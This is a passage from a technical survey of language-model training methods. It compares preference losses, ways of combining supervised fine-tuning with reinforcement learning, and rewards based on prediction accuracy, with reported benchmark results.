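The first term is zero once the preferred answer leads by the margin δ, so it stops pushing the rejected answer down. The imitated answer y\* can be an SFT example or the best-ranked of several samples from the SFT model, so it need not come from the comparison. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) found that the method clearly improved on SFT in summarisation and was competitive with RLHF, even with comparisons collected for a different model.

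Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) replaces the reference model in the DPO loss with a uniform distribution, which cancels out, and adds the negative log-likelihood of the preferred output, −log p(y_w | x). Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) applied it to a 13-billion-parameter translation model in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. For translations out of English, CPO raised an automatic quality score from 82.66 to 85.74, while DPO lowered it to 82.07 and SFT on the preferred translations lowered it to 82.42. Removing either term from CPO made the results worse, and adding the likelihood term to ordinary DPO significantly improved its results. The same automatic scorer had helped to choose the preferred translations, but bilingual raters also found an improvement, with their average rating on 400 Chinese sentences rising from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6.

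In odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), imitation is the main loss and preference a small correction. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began from a fault of SFT that mirrors DPO's. When they fine-tuned a small model on preferred answers only, the rejected answers became more probable too, because both kinds are fluent replies to the same prompt. Their loss is

−log P(y_w | x) − λ · log σ(log [odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x)]), where odds = P / (1 − P)

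P is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, and λ was between 0.1 and 0.25 in the main ORPO models. Training takes one stage, with no SFT beforehand. On a dialogue dataset, a reward model scored ORPO's answers higher than DPO's in 41.7% of cases at 125 million parameters, 49.4% at 350 million and 70.9% at 1.3 billion. These comparisons test the whole method, not the imitation term alone. ORPO's answers to the same prompt were also more alike than DPO's, as expected from a loss that keeps concentrating probability on the preferred answer.

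### When the preferred answer is not worth imitating

Pessimism about unseen answers can lower expected reward when the best answer is among them, because a preferred answer is only known to be better than the one it was compared with. If the single comparison in the three-answer example had been b over c, the imitation term would push b to 100%, for an expected reward of 0.5. The reference model earns 0.675 by giving the best answer, a, 45% of the time, and DPO alone permits a policy that splits its probability between a and b and earns 0.75. The theorem still holds, because it does not guarantee matching policies that use a, which the data do not cover.

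This is a practical concern in translation. Xu and colleagues found that their model's translations into English outscored the human references for 73% of sentences on one automatic measure, so they used the best of three candidates, two of them machine translations, as the preferred answer. SFT slightly reduced the quality of translations out of English even when it used these selected translations. Deliberately damaging the rejected translations weakened CPO. Xu and colleagues did not test damaged preferred translations, so the experiment does not show how much bad targets harm training with the combined loss.

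In some pairs in the refusal experiment, both answers complied with a harmful request. On such pairs, an imitation term trains the model to comply. Razin and colleagues found that adding an SFT term prevented the overall drop in refusals, but that plain DPO on a filtered dataset raised refusals more. The filter kept the 5% of pairs whose two answers were least similar in the model's internal representation.

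*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies DPO to pairs with clearly different quality scores, then applies SFT only to the preferred answers from close pairs, where displacement is most likely. With Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 9.37% to 14.42%, but lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, from 20.4% to 16.6%.

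As the threshold for a "close" pair rose, up to half the data moved from DPO to imitation by SFT, and the AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 14.42% to 6.48% and then 3.80%, about where the model was before any preference training. Part of that drop may come from having fewer pairs left for DPO. In the same tests, SLiC-HF (5.20%), CPO (4.25%) and ORPO (5.43%) all scored below plain DPO. Five variants without an imitation term did too, so the term may not be the cause, but these chat results don't show the large benefit found in mathematics. This is probably because the mathematics experiments imitated solutions whose final answers had passed a check, while a preferred chat answer was only judged better than one other answer.

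## Learning from demonstrations and sampled answers in one update

Developers usually train a reasoning model in two stages. They start with SFT on worked solutions, often written by a stronger model such as DeepSeek-R1, and then use RLVR on the model's own solutions. From 2025, several groups merged the stages and trained the model on both kinds of solution throughout a single run. Most reported higher scores than with the two-stage method, though later tests cast doubt on several of those comparisons.

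### Why SFT comes first, and what it costs

GRPO weights each sampled answer by its reward relative to the average for its group. If every answer to a problem is wrong, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. SFT avoids this by giving the model correct solutions to copy. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model began RLVR with an average reward of about 60% after SFT. The mixed methods tested in the paper began near zero on the same model without a separate SFT stage.

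SFT also determines which strategies are available to RL. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a small Qwen model arithmetic problems written in made-up symbols. In some problems the model had to find the result from a starting number, and in others it had to find the starting number from the result. SFT produced three versions of the model, which worked forwards, backwards, or in a direction chosen at random. All three scored about 80% on short problems. They were then trained with GRPO on longer problems, and none developed a new strategy. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the model trained on both strategies reached at least 95% by learning which one suited which problem.

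Too much SFT can damage abilities outside the training task. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, tested this with a card game in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the generalisation test. A Llama model's success rate under the changed rule peaked at 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end of SFT, and recovered to 15.4% after RL. If SFT went on too long, RL could no longer reverse the loss. The choice of data also matters. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalise better than RL if it uses a carefully mixed dataset and as many sampled answers as RL.

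Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, argue that SFT leaves RL few alternatives to explore because it trains the model towards 100% probability on each demonstrated token. They use a softer target, which takes the base model's probabilities, multiplies the demonstrated token's probability by a constant, and renormalises. With the constant used for Llama, e¹⁰, a demonstrated token to which the base model gave 1% has a target of 99.6%, but one at 0.001% has a target of only 18%. The method therefore differs from ordinary SFT mainly on tokens to which the base model gave very low probability. After the same RL stage, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.6% on six mathematics and coding tests with this method and 55.1% with ordinary SFT, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39.1% and 34.1%.

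### The reward hidden in supervised fine-tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, tried to improve SFT itself by rewriting it as reinforcement learning. For a demonstrated answer y\*, the SFT update is ∇log p(y\* | x). It can also take the form of an average over the model's own outputs:

∇log p(y\* | x) = average of [match(y) / p(y | x)] · ∇log p(y | x), over outputs y from the model

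Here match(y) is 1 if y is exactly y\* and 0 otherwise. The model samples y\* with probability p(y\* | x), which cancels the division by p(y\* | x) and leaves the original update. SFT is therefore a policy gradient with an implicit reward of 1/p(y\* | x) for the demonstration and zero for everything else. A demonstration with a probability of 1% has a reward of 100, and one with a probability of 0.01% has a reward of 10,000. Wu and colleagues argue that such large rewards destabilise training and make the model overfit to rare tokens.

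Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability p and treats that factor as a constant when computing the gradient. Since p · ∇log p = ∇p, the update follows the gradient of the token's probability instead of its log-probability. This is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for every correct next token.

The argument about instability is overstated. A reward of 100 for an answer that the model would give once in 100 attempts has an average weight of 1, and SFT doesn't sample answers from the model anyway. If the model gives a demonstrated token probability p, the upward push on the network's raw score for that token is 1 − p, which cannot exceed 1. DFT changes the push to p(1 − p), so its real effect is to reduce the weight of low-probability tokens in training.

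| Probability of demonstrated token | Implicit reward in SFT | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

That change improved results in mathematics. After training on 100,000 worked solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.2% on five benchmarks with DFT, compared with 23.6% with SFT and 21.3% before training. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 11.0% with DFT and 6.3% with SFT.

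DFT did worse at teaching medical facts. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) describe a feedback loop in which a token that gains probability also gains weight, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data and the model drifts from its starting point. Their method, ASFT, adds a penalty to the loss equal to 0.05 times the KL divergence from the base model to the policy. The table shows average accuracy after training on 10,000 examples.

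| Training | Medicine (LLaMA-2-7B) | Mathematics (Qwen2.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 12.6% |
| SFT | 33.4% | 16.7% |
| SFT plus KL | 31.0% | 16.8% |
| DFT | 29.2% | 27.8% |
| DFT plus KL (ASFT) | 42.0% | 28.8% |

The KL term helped little with ordinary SFT, but combining it with DFT produced by far the best medical result. In mathematics, most of the gain came from DFT's weights.

DFT and ASFT were both worse preparation for RL than ordinary SFT. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same RL stage from each starting point, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 50.9% after DFT, 53.6% after ASFT and 55.1% after SFT. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gaps to SFT were about three points for DFT and five for ASFT. The demonstrations were solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. A student has most to learn from such a model at the tokens it would not have chosen itself, and DFT gives those tokens almost no weight,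 which may explain the result.

### Demonstrations inside the sampled group

LUFFY, a method from 2025, puts a demonstration into the GRPO group as if the model had written it. If the model's seven answers are all wrong and the demonstration is right, the demonstration gets a weight of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. Without the demonstration, the model would have learned nothing from that problem. If all seven answers are right, the demonstration's weight is zero, so imitation fades as the model improves, without a schedule.

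GRPO normally divides a token's current probability, p, by its probability under the policy that generated it. For a demonstration, that second probability is unknown, so LUFFY in effect sets it to 1. The update then follows ∇p = p∇log p, as in DFT, so unlikely tokens have little effect on it. To counter this, LUFFY replaces p with p / (p + λ), which multiplies ∇log p by λp / (p + λ)² instead of p. With λ = 0.1, this factor is 0.083 instead of 0.01 for a token with 1% probability, and 0.09 instead of 0.9 for a token with 90% probability.

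Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, give the model only the beginning of a demonstration. Their method, Prefix-RFT, works as follows:

1. Sample all but one of the group's answers from the model as usual.
2. For the last answer, cut the demonstration at a random point and let the model finish it.
3. Score the completed answer and compute its weight within the group.
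4. Apply that weight to the model's continuation and to the borrowed prefix, but only to those prefix tokens where the model was most uncertain.

If a prefix leads to a correct answer on a problem the model usually fails, training raises the probability of the prefix's tokens. The model can finish differently from the demonstration. Prefixes are long early in training so that the model also trains on the ends of solutions. Later, they are often short.

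Huang and colleagues used Prefix-RFT to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 problems, each with one DeepSeek-R1 solution. The trained model averaged 51.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for SFT followed by RL and 50.1% for LUFFY.

### Weighting the two losses

The most obvious method is to add an SFT loss to the RL loss. In the same experiment this scored 40.1%, below SFT alone (44.1%) and RL alone (45.5%). Huang and colleagues attribute the low score to a difference in gradient size. The model assigns low probability to many demonstrated tokens, so their gradients are much larger than those from its own answers and dominate the update. Earlier mixed losses for translation and summarisation needed very small coefficients on the likelihood term for a related reason.

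Separate training runs show a similar imbalance. In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data, one with SFT and one with RLVR. SFT changed the parameters about 30 times as much. The two runs moved 45% of the parameters in opposite directions. Two unrelated sets of changes would disagree about half the time, so this figure suggests that the changes are nearly independent, although Yuan and colleagues call it severe interference. The gradient conflict ratio of about 0.5 that they report for joint training can be read the same way. The difference in size is the better-supported explanation for why simple addition fails.

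Some methods adjust the balance between the two losses during training. SRFT applies both losses in every batch and weights them according to the policy's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. CHORD changes the overall balance over time and scales the loss on each token according to the model's uncertainty. Like Prefix-RFT, UFT starts from a demonstration's prefix, but it trains on the prefix with an SFT loss of small fixed weight and uses reward only for the continuation. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, UFT scored 44.2%, four points below SFT followed by RL.

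Yuan and colleagues merge two separately trained models instead of training one jointly. They keep the largest 30% of each model's changes from the base model, rescale them, and add both sets to the base model, weighting each set by a coefficient. They choose the coefficients by checking how consistent and fluent the merged model's answers are on a few unlabelled questions. Their results match or exceed those of joint methods. The coefficient search takes about 20 GPU hours, compared with more than 600 for joint methods, but the 20 hours don't include training the two models.

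### Supervision only where the model fails

Hybrid post-training (HPT), introduced by Lv and colleagues, chooses between SFT and RL for each problem instead of using a weighted sum of the two losses. The model answers each problem eight times. If no answer is correct, the update is SFT on the demonstration, and otherwise it is RL on the eight answers. For Llama, which is weaker at mathematics, SFT also applies when only one or two answers are correct. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HPT averaged 52.7% on the same six benchmarks, compared with 46.5% for SFT followed by GRPO. It also solved the largest share of problems when allowed up to 1,024 attempts, so the gain in single-attempt accuracy did not come from narrowing the range of solutions.

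*TSRL* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that act over many steps. It uses RL throughout and adds an SFT loss on an expert's action only in situations where all eight of the model's attempts fail. When rewards only mark attempts as right or wrong, this is very close to HPT, because GRPO contributes nothing when every attempt in a group fails. The main addition is a coefficient that reduces the SFT loss to zero over training, so that the agent can eventually depart from the expert's behavior.

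Fu and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model succeeded in 80.9% of ALFWorld tasks and 69.3% of WebShop tasks after training with TSRL, compared with 76.6% and 65.8% after SFT followed by GRPO.

They also measured forgetting by taking a model already trained on WebShop, where it succeeded 64.3% of the time, and training it on ALFWorld. WebShop success fell to 58.7% with SFT followed by GRPO but rose to 68.3% with TSRL. GRPO alone also avoided forgetting, with 65.0% on WebShop, but it reached only 78.0% on ALFWorld, compared with 85.2% for TSRL.

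### Do the two losses share one objective?

Lv and colleagues wrote their switch on the basis of a theory that SFT and RL are versions of the same update. Their unified policy gradient estimator has four factors:

update = mask · (1 / reference probability) · advantage · ∇p(y | x)

For SFT, the reference probability is the model's current probability and the advantage is always 1, which gives ∇log p. For GRPO, the reference probability comes from the policy that generated the answer, the advantage is the reward relative to the group, and the mask cancels updates that would move the policy too far. The formula is meant to support the claim that the two losses do not conflict. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar view, treating SFT as a special case of RL.

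If every demonstration earns the highest possible reward, a model that copies the demonstrations perfectly maximises both the reward and likelihood terms. The mathematics datasets come close to meeting this condition because their creators discard solutions with wrong answers, but demonstrations of essay writing or conversation may earn less than the highest reward.

Even with correct demonstrations, the SFT and reward terms can favour different solutions before training reaches the optimum. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time and the only demonstration uses geometry. A reward for correct answers favours the algebra the model already does well, but SFT makes it more likely to try geometry, which it may not yet be able to carry out.

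The unified estimator also assumes that the demonstrations include every answer the model might give, each with at least some minimum frequency. The derivation needs this because it treats demonstrations as samples for a policy gradient, reweighting an average over them to stand for an average over the model's own answers. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets are far too limited to meet this assumption, and the data that both they and Huang and colleagues use have one solution per problem. The formula is useful for comparing methods, but it cannot establish that their gradients will be compatible on such data.

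Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, give both kinds of data literally the same target. They start from the tilted distribution, the best policy under a KL penalty, and train the model to match its log-probability for each answer:

loss = [log p(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β + log Z(x)]²

They estimate Z from 24 answers that the reference model gives to each problem. The target does not depend on who wrote an answer, so one store can hold demonstrations, new answers and old answers, including wrong ones. If the model gives an answer more probability than the target does, the update lowers that probability, even if the answer is a demonstration. Cheng and colleagues note that coverage still matters, because the contents of the store determine which answers the loss includes and how often.

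With Qwen3-1.7B, the method averaged 44.57% on four mathematics benchmarks, while SFT followed by DAPO averaged 42.24%. DAPO is a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. A breakdown of the gain shows that little of it came from the shared target.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT, then DAPO | 42.24% |
| Shared target, same correct demonstrations | 42.37% |
| With wrong demonstrations added | 42.70% |
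| With the reference model's answers added | 43.08% |
| With all earlier answers kept | 44.57% |

The shared target alone added 0.13 points and slightly lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. It is useful because it lets training use more data, especially the answers from earlier in training that DAPO throws away.

### A faulty baseline

Many of the reported gains are measured against SFT followed by RL, so they depend on how well that baseline was trained. Limozin and colleagues found two errors in widely used training software. To save memory, such software splits each batch into pieces and adds up their gradients. In one common configuration, the DeepSpeed library silently dropped the gradients from every piece except the first. The other error was weighting every piece equally in the loss, however many tokens it contained. Correcting both raised an SFT model's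 average score on six tests from 48.3% to 54.0%.

The DeepSpeed error weakened only the baseline, because the mixed methods ran on other software. SRFT's baseline had a different problem, a learning rate ten times lower than the other groups used. The table shows the original comparisons and the corrected one. All three comparisons use Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same training problems and the same six mathematics benchmarks.

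| Comparison by | SFT, then RL | Mixed method |
|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | 46.5% | HPT, 52.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | 48.2% | Prefix-RFT, 51.8% |
| Limozin and colleagues | 57.0% | SRFT, 53.2% (highest published) |

Corrected SFT without RL scored 52.2%, about the same as most of the mixed methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two-stage method had a much larger lead, scoring 43.7% against 21.5% for HPT, the best of the others. With the RL stage cut from 500 steps to 50, the two-stage method still scored 55.6% on Qwen and used about half as much computation as LUFFY. It trailed only on a set of science and general knowledge tests, where it scored 59.9% against SRFT's published 62.5%.

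Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT and took the other scores from the original papers. ReLIFT alternates RL with SFT on problems the model cannot solve. They could not confirm how the HPT baseline was trained. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics, and did not test whether a mixed stage after properly trained SFT would improve results further.

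Results were more favorable to mixing in tests by Zhao and colleagues, which used other training data and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. LUFFY scored 56.7% and ReLIFT 56.3%, slightly above the 55.1% from ordinary SFT followed by RL. SFT with softer targets, followed by the same RL stage, scored higher than both, at 59.6%.

Developers can also return to SFT between RL runs. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small reasoning model, describes a second RL run that brought limited improvement and eventually became unstable. The developers then went back to SFT, averaged the parameters of several models, and began a third RL run from the averaged model.

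## Using prediction accuracy as the reward

Documents rarely contain the reasoning that would have helped a model predict them, so a likelihood loss cannot train that reasoning. Reinforcement learning can train it by having the model write its own reasoning, make a prediction, and receive a reward that depends on the prediction's accuracy. The model may predict the text, a reference answer, or its own chance of being right. Conditional training also brings reward into pretraining, but its reward depends on how good the text is.

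### Naming the next token

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) call their method reinforcement pre-training (RPT). The model reads the start of a document, reasons at length, and writes down what it expects to come next. The reward is

r = 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise

The model made eight attempts to predict the token at each position, and GRPO weighted each attempt by how its reward compared with the others. The text came from OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. Many tokens in such text are easy to guess without reasoning, so training used only positions where a small model's predictions were uncertain. The 14-billion-parameter model being trained had already learned to reason from examples generated by DeepSeek-R1.

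Before RPT, on the hardest positions in held-out text, the model was right 20.4% of the time when it chose the most probable token without reasoning, but only 1.4% of the time when it reasoned first. RPT raised its accuracy with reasoning to 23.8%. Most of that increase only brought reasoning level with plain prediction. The remaining gain is about three percentage points, and it requires the model to generate a chain of reasoning for every token.

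Unlike a likelihood loss, the 0/1 reward also doesn't train the model to match the probabilities of possible next tokens. The model can become good at predicting the next token but remain poor at estimating how likely the alternatives are. Suppose the next token is "the" 60% of the time and "a" 40% of the time. The likelihood loss is lowest when the model gives exactly those probabilities, whereas RPT's expected reward is highest when the model always answers "the".

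Dong and colleagues also tested RPT as preparation for RLVR, using 256 training questions and 200 test questions. RLVR raised the original model's accuracy from 51.2% to 52.7% and the RPT model's from 56.3% to 58.3%. In a third model, continued next-token training on the same text lowered accuracy to 10.7%, and RLVR raised it only to 13.0%. This model is a weak baseline, because training a reasoning model on short written solutions probably makes it stop reasoning at length. Its low score is therefore little evidence about next-token training in general. The comparison also did not match RPT and next-token training for computation.

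### Rewarding the gain in likelihood

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replace the 0/1 reward with a difference of log-probabilities. If c is a sampled thought and x the true next token, then

r(c) = log p(x | context, c) − log p̄(x | context)

Here p̄ is a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions, and it predicts the token without any thought. A thought that raises the token's probability from 10% to 40% gets a reward of ln 4, or 1.39, while one that lowers it from 10% to 5% gets −0.69. The reward, averaged over the tokens that might come next, equals how much the thought reduces the prediction loss.

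In the experiments, RLP picks one random token from each document, samples 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens, and updates the model only through the thought tokens. The introduction describes alternating these updates with ordinary likelihood training, but the loss in the method section has no next-token term.

The no-thought baseline has no effect on the update in the algorithm Hatamizadeh and colleagues published, although they argue that its lag stabilises training and makes the reward harder to exploit. The baseline is the same for all 16 thoughts at a position, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each thought's reward. Using the plain log-probability of the true token as the reward would produce the same gradient. Subtracting the baseline is still useful for checking whether thinking helps.

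RLP has the most careful comparison with likelihood training. Sampling thoughts takes so much computation that an RLP run on 170 million tokens of text uses as much as likelihood training on 6 billion. The table gives the average accuracy of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on a dataset rich in reasoning.

| Further training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 34.5% |
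| Likelihood, 170 million tokens | 37.1% | 35.8% |
| Likelihood, 6 billion tokens | 43.9% | 37.7% |
| RLP, 170 million tokens | 49.8% | 42.5% |

The result is less clear on a general pretraining mixture. After a billion tokens of training with each method, RLP scored 46.4% in mathematics and likelihood training scored 45.3%, but RLP used far more computation. The gap in science was larger, 39.7% against 32.1%, but likelihood training had made the model worse than it was before. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored 50.1% at the start, 42.0% after likelihood training and 56.1% after RLP.

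Some of the benefit seems to come from learning early what later training teaches anyway. On a 12-billion-parameter model, RLP on 250 million tokens raised the overall average from 42.8% to 61.3%, including a rise from 54.1% to 78.8% on MMLU. That is too little text to have supplied so much new knowledge, so the model more likely learned to reason before answering. After the models with and without RLP went through the same SFT and RLVR, the gap between them shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8.

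Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with RPT on the small Qwen model. When both methods received reward at the same number of positions, RLP scored 46.0% in mathematics and RPT scored 36.7%. When both processed the same amount of text, RPT received reward at many more positions, and the gap was only about two points. Of the settings they varied, the maximum length of a thought mattered most. The overall average was 11.5% with a limit of 64 tokens, well below the untrained model's average, and 42.2% with a limit of 2,048.

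### Predicting a whole sentence

A single token is a narrow target, and many different sentences can express the same next step. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, have the model predict the next sentence instead. Their method, RLPT, uses a second language model as judge. The reward is 1 if the prediction has the same meaning as the start of the true continuation, and 0 otherwise. In a second task, the model sees the text on both sides of a missing sentence and fills it in. The objective is

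J = average reward for next sentences + λ · average reward for missing sentences, with λ between 0 and 1

Li and colleagues first required the prediction to match exactly one sentence. This failed because sentences carry uneven amounts of information. One may hold a single formula and the next an entire sub-proof. The model often predicted the content of several sentences at once and received no reward. Accepting any valid beginning of the following text made training more stable and improved results in mathematics. However, a short, safe prediction then receives the same reward as a long, difficult one.

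RLPT needs a model that can follow instructions, so each run began with SFT. The model then made eight attempts per passage. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, RLPT raised the SFT model's accuracy from 59.7% to 64.8% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 20.6% to 27.2% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Starting from the same SFT model, RLVR alone reached 27.6% on the AIME, and RLPT followed by RLVR reached 29.9%.

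Li and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same text with a likelihood loss. Their data also included selected mathematics questions with answers. RLPT's gains could therefore come partly from the data or the extra computation, which makes RLPT weaker evidence for prediction rewards than RLP.

### How early reward can work

These methods started from models that had finished or nearly finished pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied how much likelihood training a model needs before reward becomes useful. They pretrained a billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and applied RLVR to checkpoints saved along the way. They rewarded correct final answers, not text prediction.

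RLVR raised accuracy on GSM8K school math problems from about 2% to about 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, while a common rule of thumb recommends about 20 billion for a model this size. From 10 billion tokens on, RLVR alone matched SFT followed by RLVR, even though it used no worked solutions. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs didn't improve at all, depending on the random seed, and the reported scores come from the runs that did.

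Pretraining data limited how much RLVR helped on harder problems. On competition mathematics, applying RLVR directly to the checkpoints was less effective than SFT. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores before and after RLVR but did not increase the gain from RLVR. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining increased that gain substantially.

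Bansal and colleagues also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Direct RLVR raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas RLVR after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. This complicates the view that reward only sharpens what a model can already do. In these experiments, sharpening appeared when SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions. SFT lowered scores on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while RLVR left them almost unchanged.

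They then combined the losses by computing an SFT update and an RLVR update from the same parameters, each with its own optimiser, and averaging the updates. Separate optimisers stop the step sizes of one loss from distorting those of the other. This gave the best pass@32 of any method with one worked solution per problem and preserved the other abilities, but pass@1 was lower than with either loss alone.

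Changing the pretraining loss can also prepare a model for later training with reward. The likelihood loss implicitly gives a true token a reward of 1/p, where p is the probability the model assigned to it. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raises this reward to the power (1 − p)^β. For a token with a probability of 50%, the standard reward of 2 becomes 2.28 at β = −0.25 and 1.63 at β = 0.5. A negative β makes the model more certain of its predictions, and a positive β makes it less certain.

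In models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues found that β = −0.25, which makes predictions less varied, led to better mathematics results after RLVR than a positive β, although perplexity at the end of pretraining was similar. One might have expected more varied predictions to work better, since the model would explore more during reinforcement learning.

### Log-probability or probability of a reference answer

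Many questions have a reference answer but no program that can check a new one. A model can reason about such a question and earn a reward that depends on how probable the reference answer a\* has become. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* compares two versions:

- Probability: r(c) = p(a\* | x, c)
- Log-probability: r(c) = log p(a\* | x, c)

Here x is the question and c the sampled reasoning. The first version has the same expected value as sampling an answer and giving it 1 for an exact match, but with less noise, because the model computes the probability directly. The second matches the loss used in pretraining. Its gradient has two parts:

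average over c of [log p(a\* | x, c) · ∇log p(c | x) + ∇log p(a\* | x, c)]

The first part is a policy gradient on the reasoning, and the second is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the reference answer. Using log-probability as the reward therefore includes an imitation loss.

The table shows results for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers. The first accuracy column is for answers generated by picking the most probable token at each step, and the second is for answers sampled from the model's probabilities. Perplexity is measured on the reference answer, and lower is better.

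| Training | Accuracy, most probable | Accuracy, sampled | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 |
| 0/1 reward | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
| Probability | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |

All three rewards led to nearly the same accuracy when the model gave its best guess. The log-probability reward is far lower when the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 100% rather than 99%, while the other two rewards barely change. A model trained with log-probability therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer. This improves perplexity but lowers sampled accuracy, because the model sometimes samples one of the alternatives.

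Rewarding log-probability works better than rewarding probability when answers are long. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 50%, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. A thought that doubles this probability leaves the probability reward at practically zero but raises the log-probability reward by 0.69, as it would for a short answer. On written proofs, the log-probability reward lowered a Llama model's perplexity from 3.62 to 3.04, while the probability reward left it unchanged.

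SFT without reasoning also reached 3.04. The log-probability reward had improved results by eliminating the reasoning, which shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting. Early in training, the model predicted the answer better when its reasoning was shorter, so the reward favored brevity, and the reasoning never grew long again. Penalties for short reasoning or for drifting from the original model kept the reasoning long but made the results worse. Much longer training might help, since in an earlier study a similar reward beat SFT on long answers after roughly ten times as much training.

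The same collapse could also happen in RLP, which rewards thoughts in much the same way. It may not, because RLP predicts one token after each thought and leaves out the SFT part of the gradient. But the main evidence for RLP is accuracy on test questions, which does not measure how much the thoughts improve prediction of ordinary text.

### Maximising the likelihood of a correct answer

For tasks with a checker, a model also has a likelihood of success: the probability p that it answers a given prompt correctly. Expected reward is the average of p over prompts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the average of log p instead. The gradients differ by one factor:

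- Expected reward: ∇p
- Log-likelihood: ∇log p = (1/p) · ∇p

A prompt that the model solves 1% of the time therefore gets 100 times as much weight under the second objective. But p is unknown, and a few samples often contain no correct answer.

The method, called MaxRL, begins with the standard series for a logarithm:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, which is 1 minus pass@k. Taking the gradient gives

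∇log p = ∇pass@1 + (1/2) · ∇pass@2 + (1/3) · ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Since ∇pass@k = k · (1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p, stopping after T terms gives each prompt a weight of

1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(T−1) = [1 − (1 − p)^T] / p

At p = 0.01 and T = 16, this is (1 − 0.99¹⁶) / 0.01, or about 14.9. The table compares it with other objectives, including GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

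| Chance of success | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL, T = 16 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

GRPO also favours hard prompts, but it gives equally high weight to prompts that the model almost always solves.

REINFORCE sums ∇log p(y | x) over the correct samples and divides by the total number of samples, N. MaxRL divides by the number of correct samples, K, and makes no update if there are none. When at least one sample is correct, the MaxRL average is an unbiased estimate of ∇log p. With 16 samples at p = 0.01, at least one is correct 14.9% of the time, so the expected weight is 14.9 instead of the full 1/p = 100. More samples bring MaxRL's objective closer to log-likelihood, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

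The version used in practice also subtracts a baseline. If 2 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 7 and each wrong answer gets −1, and these weights are then divided by 16. This version skips groups with no correct answer, so it corresponds to T = N − 1, which lowers the weight at p = 0.01 from 14.9 to 14.0.

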